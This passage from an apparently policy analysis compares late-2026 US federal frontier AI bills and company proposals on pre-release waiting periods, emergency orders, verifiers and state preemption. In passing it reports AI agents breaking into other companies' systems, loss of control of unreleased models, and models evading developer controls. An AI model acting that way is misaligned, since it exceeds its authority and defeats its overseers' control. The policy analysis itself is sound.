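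It is unclear whether the ban would cover a waiting period. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft exempted state rules on "deployment, distribution, offering, or use after deployment". New York could argue that its waiting period only governs when a company may offer a finished model. A developer would answer that "after deployment" applies to every item in that list, and that a waiting period comes before deployment. It could add that the draft defined development to include deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

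Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. He cites a 2012 case about California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, of a kind Congress had barred states from giving. By this reasoning, a bare 30-day delay would have a fair chance of being upheld, because a developer could comply without changing how it builds or tests anything. An objection window would be much less likely to be upheld, because officials would be second-guessing the developer's decision that its model was safe enough.

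Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its broad ban on state laws would make it harmful overall. The ban would block stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expects the risks to be greater. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". When Congressman Jay Obernolte introduced his next bill, his office argued that one national standard prevents a patchwork of state laws. That argument is stronger against waiting periods than against reporting requirements.

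### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would override fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it would be a greater obstacle to a state waiting period. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The ban has no end date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets.

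The outside auditing area includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk to obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model. That would almost certainly rule out state licensing, and probably an objection window too. The transparency area covers what a developer discloses "to any State" about its safety tests, so New York could not require a useful notice either.

A state might try to get around the ban by requiring developers to wait 30 days after publishing the report the federal bill would require. Such a rule would not demand any new information or approval. But the bill protects state rules on deployment only if they place no substantive duties on developers about release, which suggests its sponsors did not want states to regulate release at all. A court might well read the ban the same way.

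### The Senate talks and the November outline

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had not published the bill's text. An override covering all state AI laws would end a state waiting period, while one limited to safety reports might still allow one.

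Three House members took the opposite approach on November 19, when they released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the final bill leaves that room, New York could add a 30-day wait to the federal duties.

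But a promise to leave state laws alone would not protect New York from a lawsuit under the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can remove that risk by allowing states to burden interstate trade in ways the courts would otherwise forbid, as it did for insurance in 1945. The Supreme Court requires Congress to make such permission unmistakably clear. A sentence expressly allowing states to delay the release of frontier models, even when the delay affects other states, would probably be enough.

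## What do the bills before Congress say about the time before release?

The federal bills differ on whether developers would have to wait before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and a bill from Senator Mark Warner would require access to a model 45 days before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would require government testing before a company releases a model to the public or uses it internally. The FRONTIER Act has no general waiting period and relies on emergency orders against particular models. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

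### The July FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he wanted rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in the three state laws. Larger companies have more duties. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales would avoid most of the duties.

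The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even though it would have to take account of more efficient training methods, which are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold.

As in the states, a developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time of release. The same would apply if a developer published the weights of a model it had previously offered only online. If a company first gave a model to customers under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it could send the report privately to the department and publish it later. Officials might then have the report weeks before the public release, but no company would have to release a model in two stages.

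Large developers would also have to register every year. Without a current registration, they could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and would risk a fine of $10,000 a day. The registration resembles New York's disclosure statement, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing to register a developer.

### Emergency orders in place of a wait

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as the states do, with thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. The process would work as follows:

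1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
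4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
5. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew that order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on June 1, 2027 and asks for a hearing on June 3. The Secretary must decide by July 3. If the decision comes that day, the order lapses on July 10 unless the Secretary has issued a final one. A final order issued on July 8 would last until October 6, and one full renewal would extend it to January 4, 2028.

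Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with the developer, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

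A developer could not generally challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it. The Secretary could therefore delay a launch for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it before a judge, though the bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts. An exception lets courts hear claims that this part of the act is unconstitutional, but it may not cover a claim that one order violates the First Amendment. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. These rules would give developers less protection than the *Freedman* safeguards, which require officials to go to court themselves.

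The bill would partly protect developers from a repeat of June 2026. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still act on other grounds. The software flaws that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5 would have been hard to present as an imminent threat to 50 people, so an administration in the same position would probably say it was protecting exports.

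### Who would warn the Secretary?

An emergency order can stop a release only if somebody sees the danger in time. Under the July bill, the department might receive a developer's report only when the public does. An earlier warning would have to come from an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the department. Every very large developer would have to hire one to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

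These assessors would report at least every six months. At OpenAI's recent pace of one new version every 56 days, three models could come out between reports. The assessors could choose to report more often, and the department could order an extra assessment at any time. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have at least a year after the first suitable license is issued to hire an assessor. The Secretary could issue emergency orders without such a delay, so for the first year or two the Secretary could stop a model but would have few dependable ways to learn about it beforehand.

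### What the revision changed

Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an overview for the AI news site Transformer, reports that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verification organizations and lets the government block dangerous models. The overview calls it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. The July version also let each developer choose its own risk thresholds, although the department would have set minimum requirements for the documents describing them.

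The revised bill has lost Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, as a sponsor, though Trahan says she is still talking to him.

### Warner's 45 days

A bill from Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would require developers to give access to a model 45 days before release. His attempt to pass it in the Senate failed on September 29.

A duty to give officials access to a model works as a waiting period if the access must begin at least 45 days before release. A developer that provides access on March 1 cannot lawfully release the model until April 15, even if officials never examine it. Executive Order 14409 also provides for access before release, but 30 days is the maximum and the developer may decline.

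Warner's bill would give officials early access to a model but no power to stop its release. If testers found a serious danger on day 40, officials would need some other power to prevent the release on day 45. FRONTIER's emergency orders would supply one, so the two bills complement each other.

### Approval under MONITOR, testing under SAFE

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison fits the launch of GPT-5.6, when OpenAI seems to have waited for approval, better than it fits the text of the June order.

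A deadline for the decision would limit delays, and a rule that silence counts as approval would turn the bill into an objection window.

In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. At the time, he called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions". Requiring approval goes considerably further, because a monitor can report a danger but not stop the launch.

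The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. MONITOR and FRONTIER leave the testing to independent organizations. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

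Maloy said companies should have to show that "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The delay would depend on how long testing takes and whether a developer may release a model before the evaluators finish. The text is still a discussion draft, and Beyer has asked experts for comments.

Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, testing before deployment would begin around September 2028. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release nine or ten more versions by then. The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

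### Two narrower bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) would create a testing program in the Energy Department. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, a developer could not deploy a covered model without complying with the program's obligations, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. It seems that a developer would have to take part in the program before release but would not have to pass a test. The department would also use the results to plan permanent oversight, and the bill text on congress.wiki lists "licensing requirements" among the subjects for the department's recommendations.

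The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models already in operation. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order would do little to stop people from running a model whose weights have been published.

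### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI's June 2026 plan would make government testing compulsory but would not give the government a veto. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model. Much like Warner's bill, the plan would create a waiting period without a power to object, but the wait would end when testing did. The plan's main protection against a reckless release would be legal liability for severe harm. Khan's paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves others to devise a workable standard. Liability also applies only after the harm is done, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than a company can pay.

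In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had written a draft bill for Congress. The bill would let the government block a model or reverse its deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. FRONTIER's list of risks is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

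Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment terms could not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a judge to block the release, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*.

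Going to a judge first makes a politically motivated block less likely and fits the First Amendment cases better than FRONTIER does. But it is slower, and the company could release the model before the judge ruled unless the law or the judge delayed the release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He has a point, because the draft would in effect leave Commerce as the only agency able to stop a model, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* notes. The government's current powers are legally doubtful, but it used them in June without asking a judge.

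Neely, a technology adviser, welcomes a test that courts can enforce but warns that a regulated company tends to set the standard at a level it can meet.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What triggers it | Before release | Grounds for stopping a model | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Release, for the report; development or any use, for an emergency order | A published report, possibly the same day | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead |
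| Warner's bill | Release | Access for 45 days | Access alone gives none | Release goes ahead after 45 days |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Official approval | Approval not given | Developer keeps waiting |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release or internal use | Government testing | Unacceptable danger | Depends on the final wording |
| OpenAI's plan | Release | Government testing with a deadline | None | Release goes ahead at the deadline |
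| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | Periodic outside evaluation | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release goes ahead |

The fifth part of an objection window is the route of appeal. FRONTIER would leave the developer to sue after a final order, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court first, as merger law does. OpenAI's plan does not provide for an objection, so the developer would have nothing to appeal.

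### Models that never leave the company

A waiting period that begins shortly before public release doesn't cover what a company does with a model before then. Suppose a company finishes training a model on January 10, 2028, and its engineers start using it the next day to write code and run experiments. The company plans to release it on June 1. A 30-day wait would begin on May 2, after the engineers had been using the model for 16 weeks. If the company decided not to release the model, the wait would never begin.

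A model can do harm before its release. It could break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or help build a more dangerous successor, and a thief could steal its weights. A strict rule on release might encourage companies to keep their best models internal for longer.

The July FRONTIER Act covers part of this gap. Like the state laws, it requires no transparency report for internal use, but large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks every three months. If the company in the example had sent its last summary on January 5, officials might not hear about the new model until April 5, twelve weeks after its engineers began using it. Officials could stop internal use at once with an emergency order, but until the summary arrived, they might not know about the model.

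Regulators would learn about accidents sooner. Loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California decided its own law did not cover.

Of the three main bills, only the SAFE draft would have the government test models before companies use them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

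Testing before internal use would be harder to define than testing before release. A company has to run a new model to find out what it can do, so the law would have to distinguish these tests from ordinary work. Testing before internal use would also slow development more, because engineers could not use a new model to build the next one until the wait ended.

### The arguments in Congress

In September, advocacy groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards, and asked for "more examination of models before they are deployed, both internally and externally". They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary promises bind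 a company only as far as it allows. This is a good argument for compulsory testing, but it leaves open whether a developer should have to wait for the results.

Some supporters of FRONTIER prefer private assessors because they distrust fixed rules. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom said that the technology moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. But competition could reward verifiers for being easy on their clients, so the July bill would have the government license verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that fail.

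The technology trade group NetChoice criticized the audits in FRONTIER's June predecessor, telling the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data-sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. Assessors would see a company's unreleased work, so the risk is real, but the July bill lets companies impose reasonable security rules on assessors and exempts their reports from public-records requests.

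Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objects to broad rules because of China. At a hearing in May 2025, he argued that the United States would win by innovating faster, and that European-style regulation would hold its developers back. Yet by September 2026 he was taking part in talks on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and, as Stan reports, impose a duty of care on AI companies. These positions can be consistent, because a power to stop one dangerous model would slow the industry little in most years, while a 45-day wait would delay every model it covers.

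### Before the new Congress

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then dies. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but committees have to start again. Progress was slow even before the election. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks after the election. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) named FRONTIER and the Senate draft from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as candidates, though a deal on the Senate draft seemed a long way off. They also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

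Democrats will control both houses from January, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles she set out in October for dealing with catastrophic and other risks from AI. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump could veto whatever passes, so Democrats will still need Republican support. Of the three main bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor so far.
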